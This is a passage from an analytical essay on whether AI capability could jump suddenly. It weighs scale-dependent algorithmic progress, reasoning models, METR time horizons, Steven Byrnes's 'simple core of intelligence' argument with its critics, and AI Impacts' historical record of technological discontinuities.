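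A new method may also be badly suited to existing chips. If it could use only 1 percent of the available compute at first, it would start at 10^8 units in the example and only tie with the old method. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes explains in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) that the original transformer's memory demands on long texts left chips mostly idle until a 2019 technique made longer texts practical. Collecting data can cause a similar delay. If a method learned from a robot's own actions, developers would first have to record enough of those actions.

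Poor tuning makes the jump much smaller. If the first version of the new method has an error 30 percent higher than its best possible value, the jump shrinks from 5.7 years to 2.4. If the error is 50 percent higher, the jump shrinks to about eight months. The rest of the gain comes later, as people learn to use the method well.

### From LSTMs to transformers

The best-studied case is the change from long short-term memory networks (LSTMs) to transformers. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries forward a summary of what it has read, while a transformer can access earlier tokens directly.

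In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues used more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard text collections to estimate how quickly language-model training became more efficient. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given error halved about every eight months, with a 90 percent interval of 2 to 22 months. Over the whole period, efficiency rose about 22,000-fold. This gain could have come from steady, small improvements or from a few large ones.

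Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for the figure of 22,000. They began with ablations, replacing one component with an older version and measuring how much more compute the model needed to reach the same error. On a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, training was 1.17 times as efficient with a newer activation function, 1.44 times with a newer way of encoding word order, and up to 1.87 times with changes to normalization, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range. Changing the learning rate schedule made a difference of less than 5 percent.

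The combined savings were smaller than the changes' separate effects predicted. Four changes made since 2017 should together have given a gain of 3.55 times, but the measured gain was 1.33 times. Moving from an LSTM to a modern transformer should have given 21.7 times, but the measured gain was 7.9 times. Gundlach and colleagues then added estimates from other research for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token. The total was still only about 76 times, which left a factor of 290 unaccounted for.

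They next trained LSTMs and transformers of different sizes, up to about 29 million parameters. After subtracting an estimated floor of 1.9 from the loss, they fitted these curves:

- LSTM: 39.7·C^(−0.067)
- Modern transformer: 86.2·C^(−0.093)

These curves have the same form as the invented ones, with a higher a and a steeper b for the new method. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at one level of error and 29 times as efficient at a lower one. Its advantage was about 77 times when extrapolated to the compute of 2017. A transformer with 2017-style components had an exponent of 0.089, almost as steep as the modern transformer's, so later refinements hardly changed how the design scales.

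At the compute of 2023, about 10^22 arithmetic operations, the extrapolated gains were as follows.

| Source of the gain | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352 times |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7 times |
| Everything that gives the same gain at all scales | 2.6 times |
| All together | About 3,360 times |

Because the gains multiply, Gundlach and colleagues compare them by their logarithms. By that measure, the change to transformers accounts for 72 percent of the total. Chinchilla's better balance between model size and data raises the share from methods whose advantage depends on scale to 88 percent. A factor of 6.5 in the original 22,000 remains unexplained.

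If this is right, much of the apparent progress in algorithms after 2017 came from using more compute on a method researchers already had. In Byrnes's example, if transformers' lead over LSTMs were ten times larger at the scale of 2025 than at the scale of 2018, the usual statistics would show a tenfold improvement in algorithms between those years, even if nobody had changed the algorithm.

Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, used figures from an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper to estimate progress at a fixed amount of compute. Its *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calculates that efficiency at 10^18 operations would have doubled about every 13 months, compared with every 7 months when compute grew. The switch to transformers supplied nearly all of the slower gain as well. Forethought also thinks Gundlach and colleagues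 understate the role of scale, because they assume that mixture-of-experts designs give a twofold gain, while two other studies estimate gains of 7 and 20 times at large scales.

The exact numbers deserve little trust, because extrapolating this far greatly magnifies small errors in the exponents. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the exponents by 25 percent while keeping the measured result at 10^16 operations fixed, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860 times. Varying the gap another way gave a range of 17 to over 2 million times. The LSTMs may also have had worse settings, since researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time learning how to scale LSTMs.

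Anson Ho, who led the work on the 22,000-fold estimate, makes a similar criticism in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, calling an extrapolation over five orders of magnitude heroic. He still thinks the paper gives considerable support to the idea that the gains depend on scale. The steeper curve is better supported because it appeared in the experiments.

The rule for two curves gives a rough size for the jump the transformer could have caused. Compute for notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year, so a 77-fold gain in 2017 equals about three years of growth. If nobody had found the transformer until 2023, the 352-fold gain would have equaled about four years, still well below ten, because the transformer's exponent is only 39 percent larger than the LSTM's. The real jump was probably smaller than three years, since researchers adopted the transformer gradually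 and first trained it at modest scale.

We can't tell from the record of language-model error whether there was a visible step in 2017. Ho and colleagues modeled efficiency as growing at a steady exponential rate, so their smooth trend is partly an assumption. Their interval for the halving time is also wide enough to be consistent with a step of a few years. The fitted curves do imply that the rate changed. With compute growing 4.1-fold a year, the part of the loss above the floor falls by about 9 percent a year for LSTMs and 12 percent for transformers.

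### How fast the old methods improve

Steady improvement in existing methods makes a jump smaller, because a new idea is measured against a faster trend. In the invented example, the 9,500-fold gain equals 5.7 years of progress if only compute grows. If refinements also make the old method three times as efficient every year, the jump shrinks to 3.4 years. If they make it ten times as efficient every year, the jump shrinks to 2.3 years.

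Estimates of this background rate vary widely. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how quickly the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls.

| Estimate | What it covers | Efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Known methods, 2012–2023 | 2.1 times |
| Ho and colleagues | Learning to predict text, 2012–2023 | About 3 times |
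| Epoch AI (Ho's own guess) | All training, recent models | 10 times (2 to 50) |
| MIRI | Models from 2023–2025, including post-training | 16 to 60 times |

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an algorithm. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that much of the gain comes from better training data, though he says his evidence is mostly experience. Ho agrees that data matter a great deal. He points out that DeepSeek-V3's design is not very different from that of GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, yet a tenfold gain every year would make DeepSeek-V3 a million times as efficient.

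Byrnes estimates that, apart from the transformer, changes to the learning method have added less than a factor of ten since 2018. He checks this against nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, while nanochat costs $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware could account for a factor of 6, better learning methods for 5, more efficient use of chips for 2.5 and better data for 8, which multiply to 600. He chose these factors to show that his account could fit, so they aren't independent evidence for it. He says he has never trained a language model.

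A commenter objected that Gundlach and colleagues tested about six changes, while the field has produced more than forty, and that one newer optimizer gives a twofold gain by itself. Gundlach replied that many of the missing methods fall outside the period his paper tried to explain. If better data and dozens of refinements now drive progress, together they produce a fast, steady trend, and a new idea would have to be unusually good to stand out from it.

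A company might still have found a much better method and kept it secret. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) looked for such advantages in 809 models released between 2022 and 2025. Some developers trained more efficiently than others, but training compute explained 80 to 90 percent of the performance differences at the frontier. A secret method equivalent to several years of progress should have made one company's best models perform far better than expected from their compute.

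### How long an idea can stay overdue

A big overhang requires an idea to stay undiscovered long after it would have become useful. Forethought argues that a method that improves efficiency by a factor of 3 today might improve it by a factor of 100 if people found it later, when they had more compute. But a larger advantage is harder to miss. If nobody had invented the transformer by 2026, even a badly built one might be 100 times as efficient as an LSTM, so someone who tried it would notice at once.

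Gundlach and colleagues worry about the opposite problem, that methods which depend on scale look unpromising in small experiments and researchers discard them too early. This is a danger near the crossing point, but it matters less once the overhang is large, because a test at the crossing point then takes only a small share of the compute used in the largest runs. In the invented example, when the largest runs use 10 billion units, a test at the crossing point uses one ten-thousandth as much, so a lab can easily test well past it. The ideas most likely to remain overdue are therefore ones nobody has thought of trying. If the principle behind human learning is one of them, more compute may do little to help people find it.

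Developers corrected a mistake in how they balanced model size and data fairly soon. They followed the recommendations of Kaplan and colleagues from 2020 until the Chinchilla results in 2022. Byrnes suggests that the correction didn't come sooner partly because the mistake hardly mattered until training runs were very large, and partly because finding it took many expensive runs. At the scale of 2023, the correction was worth a 3.7-fold increase in compute, or about a year of compute growth.

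Byrnes's larger question is how quickly people get the best out of a new method. They might come close to the limit of their data and hardware very soon, or they might first have to find a huge number of improvements over thousands of person-years. He thinks the history of language models suggests that tuning is quick, which is one reason he expects a sudden advance if a different kind of AI replaces them. His own figures still allow for a delay, because he guesses that better use of chips could make an early, careless implementation up to 20 times as efficient, a gain equal to about two years of compute growth.

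### Reasoning models

Reasoning models fit the overhang pattern in one respect, because their training method may depend on starting from a capable model. Reinforcement learning needs some successful attempts to reward, and a weak model produces almost none on hard problems. Ho suspects that reasoning training would have been a waste of time on GPT-2. Forethought thinks the method probably depends on scale but notes that nobody has measured this cleanly.

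The Epoch Capabilities Index gives a broader view than any one test because it combines results from many tests into a single scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 130 in June 2024, the highest score at that point. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the first two reasoning models, scored 136.6 that September. For comparison, GPT-5 scores 150.

Models without reasoning gained about 6 points a year, so the 6.6-point rise equals 1.1 years of progress. Three months had passed, which leaves a jump of a little under a year. Between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the top score had risen by only about 3 points a year, which would make the jump about two years. The 90 percent interval for o1-mini runs from 133 to 138, so the jump could also have been much smaller.

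An independent comparison gives a similar result. Ho and a colleague estimated that early reasoning models improved as much on science and math tests as they would have with ten times the training compute. When training compute grows 4.1-fold a year, a tenfold increase takes 1.6 years.

The faster rate of improvement has mattered more than the initial jump. Since the first reasoning models, the top score has risen by about 14 points a year, up from 6. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 in September 2026. Over two years, the extra 8 points a year add up to 16 points, about three times the initial jump.

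But reasoning may not explain the whole speed-up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90 percent acceleration to April 2024, five months before o1-mini came out. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* puts the rates at about 8 points a year before that month and 15 after it, and warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. Something other than reasoning may have improved first. The early date could also come from the fitting method, which uses two lines that have to meet and so can show a sudden jump as a bend that begins before it.

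Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports results consistent with a jump. It fits eight kinds of curve to four measures of progress and checks how well each curve predicts later results. On three of the measures, the best fit was a pair of separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models had a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several accelerating curves fit nearly as well, so the data don't rule out a smooth speed-up.

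The three measures consist mainly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. The fourth, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives models five attempts to write working code for unusual machine learning problems, without outside tools. The speed-up may have been limited to the kinds of task developers trained for, but WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes a change hard to detect.

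### Time horizons and their ceiling

One of the three measures that sped up comes from METR, an organization that tests AI systems on long tasks. Its time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person takes. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* reports that horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and have since grown about tenfold a year. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found a faster recent rate, a doubling every 89 days since 2024, although METR corrected its method in March and lowered some recent values by up to 20 percent. Epoch AI estimates a much smaller acceleration, 40 percent, starting in October 2024. The size of the acceleration depends on which models one includes and where one starts the trend.

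The faster growth may be temporary. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* expects it to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of developers' compute. Developers who use very little of their compute on a method can increase that share many times over within a year or two, but after that the method's compute can grow only as fast as their total compute. If so, the steeper trend comes partly from developers using up an overhang over several years. They could have produced a larger jump by shifting their compute all at once.

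METR's latest figures can't show whether this slowdown has begun. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and it estimated Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at "at least 16 hours". Globaia, a secondary source, gives the longest horizon as roughly 17 hours in April 2026 and repeats the warning. METR also described its June figures for GPT-5.6 Sol as not robust. The measure could now miss a jump completely, because a model with a 40-hour horizon and one with a 400-hour horizon would both complete nearly all the tasks.

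### What an index can hide

An overall index can also hide a jump in a single ability. If an index were the average of 40 tests and a new method raised one score from 5 to 75 percent, the average would rise by less than two points. Epoch's index is more complicated than an average, but it also reduces many abilities to one number. GPT-6 Astra, for example, has the highest overall score and leads on mathematics, but not on software engineering.

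*General capability* makes a more basic objection, comparing the index to IQ. Modeling assumptions determine the size of a point, so a rise from 130 to 135 isn't necessarily as large an improvement as a rise from 150 to 155. The choice of tests also depends on what current models can do. A jump of "one year" on the index is therefore only a rough description.

The index is still reasonable for detecting a jump to general AI, which would have to raise scores on most tests at once, but it is poorly suited to detecting a sudden advance in one important skill, such as designing AI experiments. For example, the first o3 results on ARC-AGI-1 equaled 57 years of progress at the earlier rate of the GPT models. The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 raised the top score on the index by only 2.4 points, less than half a year of progress even at the index's old rate.

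## The argument from a simple core of intelligence

Neither transformers nor reasoning models seem to have advanced general capability by more than about three years' worth of progress at once, but Steven Byrnes thinks a future method could go from obscurity to producing superintelligence in two years or less. By superintelligence he means AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues in detail for steps 4 and 5, that the missing idea will arrive more or less complete and that capability will then leap.

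Byrnes calls the missing idea a "simple(ish) core of intelligence". He thinks people have it and language models don't, and that developers make up for this with huge amounts of compute and engineering. General AI, as he uses the term, could write a business plan, found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help. He doesn't expect language models ever to manage this, but he does expect someone to find a method that works more like the brain, probably in 5 to 25 years.

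Byrnes illustrates the difference with remote-controlled robots. A person gets better at operating an unfamiliar one after a few hours of practice, and nobody has to do research to adapt the human brain to it. He thinks a single AI design could do the same with any machine or job, in which case the generalization gap would close in all fields at about the same time.

The case has five main premises, and Byrnes defends some of them much more than others.

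| Premise | Support in the essay |
|---|---|
| Language models will not reach general AI | Stated; he declines to argue for it |
| The cortex runs one fairly uniform learning algorithm, the main source of human intelligence | Mostly stated |
| The brain's design fits in a small genome and differs little from a chimpanzee's | Argued briefly |
| Training human-level AI takes about one gaming GPU | Stated as a guess, with a reference to his earlier work |
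| Only 0 to 30 person-years of research separate "seemingly irrelevant" from superintelligence | Argued at length |

### The cortex and the genome

The cortex is the folded outer layer of the brain. Byrnes describes it as 100 million repeating units, each with about six layers of neurons, which start out with random settings and learn from experience. The same kind of tissue learns to see, to speak and to plan a trip to the moon. If one algorithm does all this, a programmer who understood it could write software that does it too. Neuroscientists have proposed dozens of theories about the six layers, but these contradict each other and have produced only toy simulations. Byrnes concludes that there is a very powerful learning algorithm that no one has discovered yet.

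For readers who doubt that the cortex is so uniform, he also argues from the size of the genome. Its roughly three billion base pairs can hold about 750 megabytes of information. An adult brain has about 100 trillion connections, or about 17,000 for every bit in the genome, so genes can't list the connections one by one. They must contain something much more compact, such as a building plan and some rules for learning.

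It is less clear how compact the core is. A commenter on the essay estimates that the part of the genome that codes for the brain is about one megabyte, roughly the length of a 25,000-line computer program. A program that long can't contain millions of separate tricks, but it could easily contain dozens of inventions, each hard to find.

In a reply to the essay, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt makes a similar point about language models. He says a 30-page guide could explain most of how they work, yet it took many years of research to get this far, and the brain looks more complicated to him. Byrnes himself argues that simple ideas can take a long time to find, as with Judea Pearl's framework for reasoning about cause and effect, which is elegant but came after decades of confusion. This helps explain why nobody has found the core yet, but it also means the last few pieces could take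 as long to find as the first.

Another commenter, who had worked on models of the basal ganglia (deeper parts of the brain that help select actions), questioned whether the cortex is the missing part. In this commenter's view, the cortex builds a predictive model of the world, roughly as a transformer does. Language models would then lack something found elsewhere in the brain, which developers could add to existing models. A third commenter pointed out that several quite different network designs now match transformers without clearly beating them, which suggests that they share a bottleneck and improve mainly with scale. Someone replied that the bottleneck could lie in the whole approach, as Byrnes believes. The performance of existing designs can't settle this, because none of them is the algorithm he has in mind.

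AI Impacts discusses the same idea under the name "one algorithm". Its reasons for thinking intelligence might be simple include that it evolved relatively quickly and that deep learning might already be the algorithm. If deep learning is the algorithm, Byrnes's argument is weaker, because the remaining work would mostly be adding hardware and making adjustments, which usually brings gradual progress. If the algorithm is still missing, the rarity of past jumps is still evidence against his view.

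### Chimpanzees

Byrnes also argues from evolution. He says that little evolution separates humans from chimpanzees, yet humans went on to invent farming, science and rockets without any further change in the brain's design. These inventions have little to do with life on the African savannah. If a small change to an ape's brain had such large effects, a small change to an algorithm might too.

Christiano had answered this argument in his 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds", which Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) later debated in writing. He argued that selection steadily improves whatever it selects for, while other traits can change abruptly. Evolution didn't select chimpanzees for usefulness, since those slightly better at chemistry would have had no more offspring than the rest. AI developers do select for usefulness, so Christiano expects it to improve much more smoothly in AI than it did in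 apes.

AI Impacts agrees and adds that if someone had bred animals for human-like achievements, they could probably have produced a humanlike but somewhat less capable animal with a brain the size of a chimpanzee's. It also doubts that individual intelligence explains most of humans' success. Language lets people share inventions, so a group can know far more than any of its members.

The timing of farming supports this second point. People with modern anatomy have existed for about 300,000 years but have farmed for only about 12,000, with the same brain design throughout. That brain made farming possible, but knowledge had to accumulate first. Machines could accumulate knowledge much faster. A million copies of an AI that each think a hundred times as fast as a person would do 100 million person-years of thinking in a year.

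Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, thinks Christiano's reply misses the main lesson. Evolution adds only a few genes at a time, and every gene in a chimpanzee is there because it helped chimpanzees. He argues that if people gained so many new abilities at once, there must be small changes that turn a narrow mind into a very general one. In his view, Christiano's answer explains why evolution didn't select for such a change, but the change exists, and AI researchers might come across it.

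Yudkowsky is right that the comparison is evidence for a design of this kind, but it is weaker evidence for a jump. The ancestors of people and chimpanzees separated more than six million years ago, and our ancestors' brains roughly tripled in size through a series of species. Those species are now extinct, which makes the change look more abrupt than it was.

Yudkowsky also conceded in 2021 that gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model's parameters, had given AI another way to gain some human abilities. It learns shallower patterns than evolution did, but from far more data. The more abilities AI gains this way before anyone finds the core, the less the core will add.

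### One gaming GPU

Byrnes guesses that human-level AI running at human speed will need about as much computing power as one gaming graphics card provides, even for training from scratch. He expects training to take a thousandth of the compute used for language models in 2022. Training GPT-4 took about 2×10^25 operations, so a thousandth of that is about 2×10^22. He bases his guess on his views about which computations the brain performs, and he doesn't defend it in the essay.

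In practice, he expects researchers to use about ten H100s, a common data-center chip, and to finish a training run in a couple of weeks. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, so ten of them at full speed would need 23 days, which roughly matches his estimate. A commenter gives a higher estimate of 3×10^23 operations for a human brain's lifetime computation, and says that much compute cost about $200,000 in 2025, which even a small company could afford.

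The brain's low energy use and short training make it plausible that a very efficient algorithm exists, but the first working version is unlikely to be the most efficient one. Greenblatt expects early versions to need far more compute. He predicts that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU, someone will use a much larger cluster to train a system that automates big parts of AI research.

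By Byrnes's own figures, a version of the new method a thousand times less efficient than he expects would cost as much to train as GPT-4, and several companies can now afford that many times over. A big company could therefore reach human level with a crude version before a small team got there with an efficient one. For Byrnes's scenario to happen, the big companies would have to ignore the method until it was already efficient. He thinks they might, because a method attracts little money or attention if language models can already do everything it does.

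### From irrelevant to superintelligent

Step 5 depends most on Byrnes's estimate of how much research remains once the new method does something impressive. He estimates 0 to 30 person-years, which would take a team of 15 two years at most. He says that in AI 2027, a detailed scenario of how language models might lead to superintelligence, the same progress takes millions of person-years of research.

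Byrnes attributes the difference mainly to the fact that language models learn by imitation. If a certain reply often follows a certain question in the training text, the model starts giving that reply. This produces useful abilities early, but he thinks it also creates a ceiling near the limits of existing human knowledge. People learn differently. If Alice doesn't understand something Bob says, she asks him what he means instead of repeating it in similar situations. Children who grow up without a grammatical language can even create one, as happened with Nicaraguan Sign Language.

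An AI that learned this way would get no head start from copying. It would have to understand a great deal before it could do anything a language model couldn't, and until then few people would notice it. Byrnes thinks any obstacle serious enough to keep it from superintelligence would also stop it before that point, so most of the work would be done by the time the method looked promising.

Suppose people score 100 on some measure of ability and the best language model scores 80. A new method starts at zero and gains 10 points a month. For eight months it looks useless because language models do better. Four months later it scores 120. The method improved at a constant rate, but the best available AI's score stayed flat for eight months and then rose steeply. This is a change of rate, not a jump. It becomes a jump if nobody tests the versions in between, or if a single training run covers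 the whole distance, which Byrnes doesn't rule out.

His analogy is AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled player took a lot of work, but getting it from there to far beyond the best players took very little more, since human level is a natural stopping point only for programs that copy humans.

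Greenblatt accepts that a learner like this would not be limited to human level, but he thinks going far beyond that level would be harder than Byrnes suggests. He measures ability in standard deviations, which describe how widely people's abilities vary. He estimates that AlphaZero gained two to four standard deviations for each tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, going from a skilled player (two standard deviations above the median) to a strongly superhuman one (7.5 above) would take about 30 to 300 times as much compute. For AI systems that match top human experts, he expects a gain of only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase, so the same improvement would take nearly 40,000 times as much compute.

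Whether a 40,000-fold increase in compute is a lot depends on the starting point. If human level takes ten H100s, as Byrnes thinks, superhuman level would take about 400,000, and the largest data centers already have computing power on that scale. If human level takes as much compute as GPT-4 did, superhuman level would take far more than any training run so far has used, and progress would have to wait for better algorithms or more chips. The AlphaZero analogy therefore supports a sudden climb only if Byrnes's guess about the gaming GPU is roughly right.

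The history of game programs also weakens the analogy. Chess and Go programs took years to progress from ordinary play to champion level. The original AlphaGo, which began by imitating human games, beat a top professional before AlphaZero existed. Another commenter on the essay notes that a game gives a program unlimited practice and an exact score, while the founder of a new company has neither.

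AI Impacts considers whether AlphaZero was a jump, at least in the number of games one system could play well. AI Impacts had not investigated this, but points out that a jump would be weak evidence if nobody had put much effort into increasing that number before.

Greenblatt expects developers to combine the new method with imitation, which would make it useful sooner and its rise more gradual. Byrnes thinks imitation would hinder the method, just as a module in Alice's brain that made her repeat whatever Bob said would hinder her learning. He expects a hybrid to be no better than a language model. Greenblatt replies that people learn a great deal from what others say and do, and that developers only need to find some way to use the same data. AlphaGo supports his view, since its developers found a way to use human data.

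### Sudden progress without self-improvement

Most predictions of a very fast takeoff rely on AI that improves itself. Byrnes's doesn't, and he explains why with a formula from Bostrom:

rate of improvement = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving an AI, and recalcitrance is how hard the AI is to improve. In AI 2027, improvement keeps getting harder, but AI researchers increase the effort even faster. Byrnes thinks once someone discovers the core, improvement will be so easy that a few people can do it.

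Byrnes lists several easy ways to go beyond human level once an AI works like a brain. Developers could give it more neurons, run it faster, make a million copies, or let the copies merge what they have learned, none of which is possible with a person. The AI would also become good at AI research, but he expects that skill to come from the same core as all its others. The sudden jump would therefore happen before the AI could improve itself, and self-improvement would only speed up the progress that followed.

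### What could slow it down

An objection in the style of Christiano's "Takeoff speeds" is that these advantages could be useful before AI reaches human level. A crude system that runs in thousands of copies, or thinks ten times as fast as a person, could do valuable work while still worse than people in other respects. Developers would use every easy advantage as soon as it helped, and AI would pass through many useful levels of ability before reaching the highest.

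Byrnes replies that gradual progress needs a bottleneck, and that copying, speed and size can't be the bottleneck if they are easy to achieve. The bottleneck would have to let the method do impressive work that is clearly on the way to general AI, but still keep it from superintelligence after hundreds of person-years of experiments. He can't think of anything that fits. If researchers get stuck on a detail, he expects the answer to be in the 100,000 existing papers about how the brain works.

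One commenter on the essay suggests that the brain's algorithm might consist of about 20 innovations. Evolution works through small changes that each have to be useful, so an AI with only some of the innovations should already work to some degree, perhaps at the level of an unskilled worker or at enormous cost. Researchers would then have to find the rest one by one. The commenter admits that a single innovation might provide most of the value. Another commenter adds that people may copy the parts in a different order from the one in which they evolved. For example, a copy of a modern steam engine may not run at all until the last part is in place.

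Byrnes accepts that the kind of AI he describes will work badly before it works well, but he thinks the early versions will be worse than language models, so nobody will pay attention to them. That may be true of a version with three of the 20 innovations, but it is less obvious for one with 15. The essay gives no strong reason to think the last five would come quickly.

Greenblatt suggests that the first systems to match top human experts might be inefficient, needing a thousand times as much compute as a brain uses in a lifetime. How long it would take to close that gap depends on how fast algorithms improve. If efficiency triples every year, as Ho and colleagues estimated for language models, a thousandfold gain takes about six years. If it improves tenfold every year, the gain takes three years. Only the highest published estimate, 60 times a year, would close the gap within Byrnes's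 two years, taking 20 months.

Byrnes addressed this kind of delay in a note he added to the essay in July 2026. The note refers readers to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, which argues that tuning is quick. There he also gives two reasons why a brain-like method would improve even faster than language models did. It wouldn't depend on training data, so nobody would have to spend years collecting better data. Its training runs would also be cheap, so researchers could test many more ideas. He doesn't consider the comparison with language models strong evidence either way, and his second reason assumes that the method would need little compute, which is only his guess.

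Greenblatt puts the chance of the most extreme scenario at about 3 percent. In that scenario, a small team with less computing power than 32 H100s goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any better-funded group builds powerful AI. This scenario is much narrower than Byrnes's prediction, which allows up to two years. Greenblatt gives about 10 percent to the broader possibility that, before AI can fully automate AI research, a sudden advance in algorithms will bring at least two years of progress at once.

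### The progress of coding agents

Byrnes's case matters much less if language models reach general AI first. In an interview in early 2026, he addressed the rapid progress of coding agents, which write and test software with little supervision. He said he hadn't installed one himself but believed the enthusiastic reports, and that he would probably have expected language models to be less powerful by then. He also withdrew his earlier prediction that they would plateau. He said language models can keep improving while some human abilities stay out of reach, just as chess programs keep getting better at chess.

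He offered two explanations for the success of coding agents. The internet contains so much code that most programming tasks resemble something in the training data. AI companies also spend billions of dollars a year on specialized data and practice tasks, and they have worked especially hard on programming. He therefore warned against expecting the same progress in every field. He would bet against language models taking over 80 percent of salaried jobs, though without much confidence.

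He thinks language models can't build new knowledge on top of other new knowledge for months or years. A model might come up with a new mathematical concept, but it can keep the concept only in its context window, the text it is currently processing. He argues that to develop a whole field, it would have to keep changing its own parameters in ways that made it smarter, and he doesn't think language models can do this. In an extreme example, he imagines millions of them sealed in a box for thousands of years with a virtual world to explore and no new training data. He doesn't think they would invent science, as people in a similar position did.

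He also played down reinforcement learning, because a long attempt at a problem may reveal only whether the answer was right, which is one bit of information. He mentioned a study in which a model without this training usually found the trained model's answer within a thousand tries. Picking one answer out of a thousand takes about ten bits, whereas he credited training on text with hundreds or thousands of bits. He added that researchers outside the leading companies may not know the best methods.

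Later results are evidence against part of this answer. For example, GPT-6 Astra's efficient play in unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 games looks more like figuring something out than recalling it. But each game is short, so Byrnes can still argue that language models fail when they have to build on their own discoveries for months.

In the interview, he compared language models to airplanes and brain-like AI to rockets. A better heat shield helps a rocket but not an airplane, and likewise an idea that doesn't improve language models may still be part of the core. If he's right, developers can't simply add the new parts to existing models, which is what Greenblatt expects them to do. But anyone could use the same comparison to defend an obscure idea that doesn't work yet.

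One of Byrnes's examples would make a fairer test. He guessed that if he spent a year inventing a complicated programming language and kept it off the internet, he would use it better than a coding agent could. Researchers could give a person and an AI the same manual for such a language and several months of practice. If the AI kept improving for as long as the person did, it would be doing something Byrnes thinks language models can't do.

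## How often other technologies have jumped

Byrnes bases his case for a jump mainly on the brain. Earlier inventions offer separate evidence on step 5, because people often recorded how much new methods improved on old ones. AI Impacts searched these records for technologies that suddenly improved far beyond their past trend.

### Ten events in 38 trends

AI Impacts gathered about ninety suggestions of possible jumps by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty, and searching Google Images for graphs with abrupt changes. For each case it pursued, it chose a measure, such as the pounds of cotton one worker could clean in a day, and looked for historical figures. At each new record, a researcher judged whether earlier progress looked linear or exponential, chose the period over which it did, and used the average rate over that period as the trend.

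The researchers seldom tried other curves, though the choice of curve sometimes greatly changes the size of a jump. The steamship Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which equals around 400 years of progress on the usual trends. But British warships had been growing along a steeper curve, a hyperbola, and by that curve the Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years early.

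The Eiffel Tower was about 10,000 years early by one measure of height, but the researchers didn't judge this jump robust, because builders had hardly raised the record since the pyramids and there was little trend to break. Ten events were both robust and large, meaning worth at least a century of progress:

| Event | Date | What jumped | Years of progress at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
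| Great Eastern | 1850s | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Length of bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive power per unit of weight | About 7,000 |
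| Intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of delivering a weapon | About 500 |
| YBa2Cu3O7, a ceramic | 1987 | Temperature of superconduction | 140 |

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) gives the number of trends as 37 at the start and 38 at the end, without explaining the difference. AI Impacts uses 38 on its main page. Twelve trends contained a large, robust jump, which is 32 percent by either count. There are more trends than events because one event can affect several measures. For example, the pyramid counts in three trends for the height of structures.

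AI Impacts treats its results as a loose upper bound for similar technologies, because it looked for cases that seemed sudden and followed some of them for centuries. The 32 percent is therefore not the chance that a typical technology will jump. On average, each trend had one large, robust jump per thousand years. At that rate, a trend followed for twenty years would have about a 2 percent chance of one. The average includes long periods before 1800, when jumps were rarer or at least left fewer records. Grace concluded that large jumps were still uncommon, but more common than she had thought.

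### Nuclear weapons and critical mass

An explosive's relative effectiveness is the number of kilograms of TNT needed to produce the same effect as one kilogram of that explosive. Over about a thousand years, chemical explosives improved from roughly 0.5 to 2 on this scale. The first nuclear weapons reached about 4,500.

Grace (2015), in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, suggests two reasons why nuclear weapons brought a sudden jump in explosive power. The first is that matter typically stores about 100,000 times as much nuclear energy as chemical energy, with a wide gap between the two. This alone doesn't guarantee a jump, because a powerful new method can start out weak. Jet engines can drive a car much faster than piston engines, yet the first jet cars to overtake other cars were only slightly faster. The second reason is that a nuclear chain reaction needs a critical mass of material.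 With too little, not enough neutrons hit other atoms to keep the reaction going, so nobody could build a weak first version.

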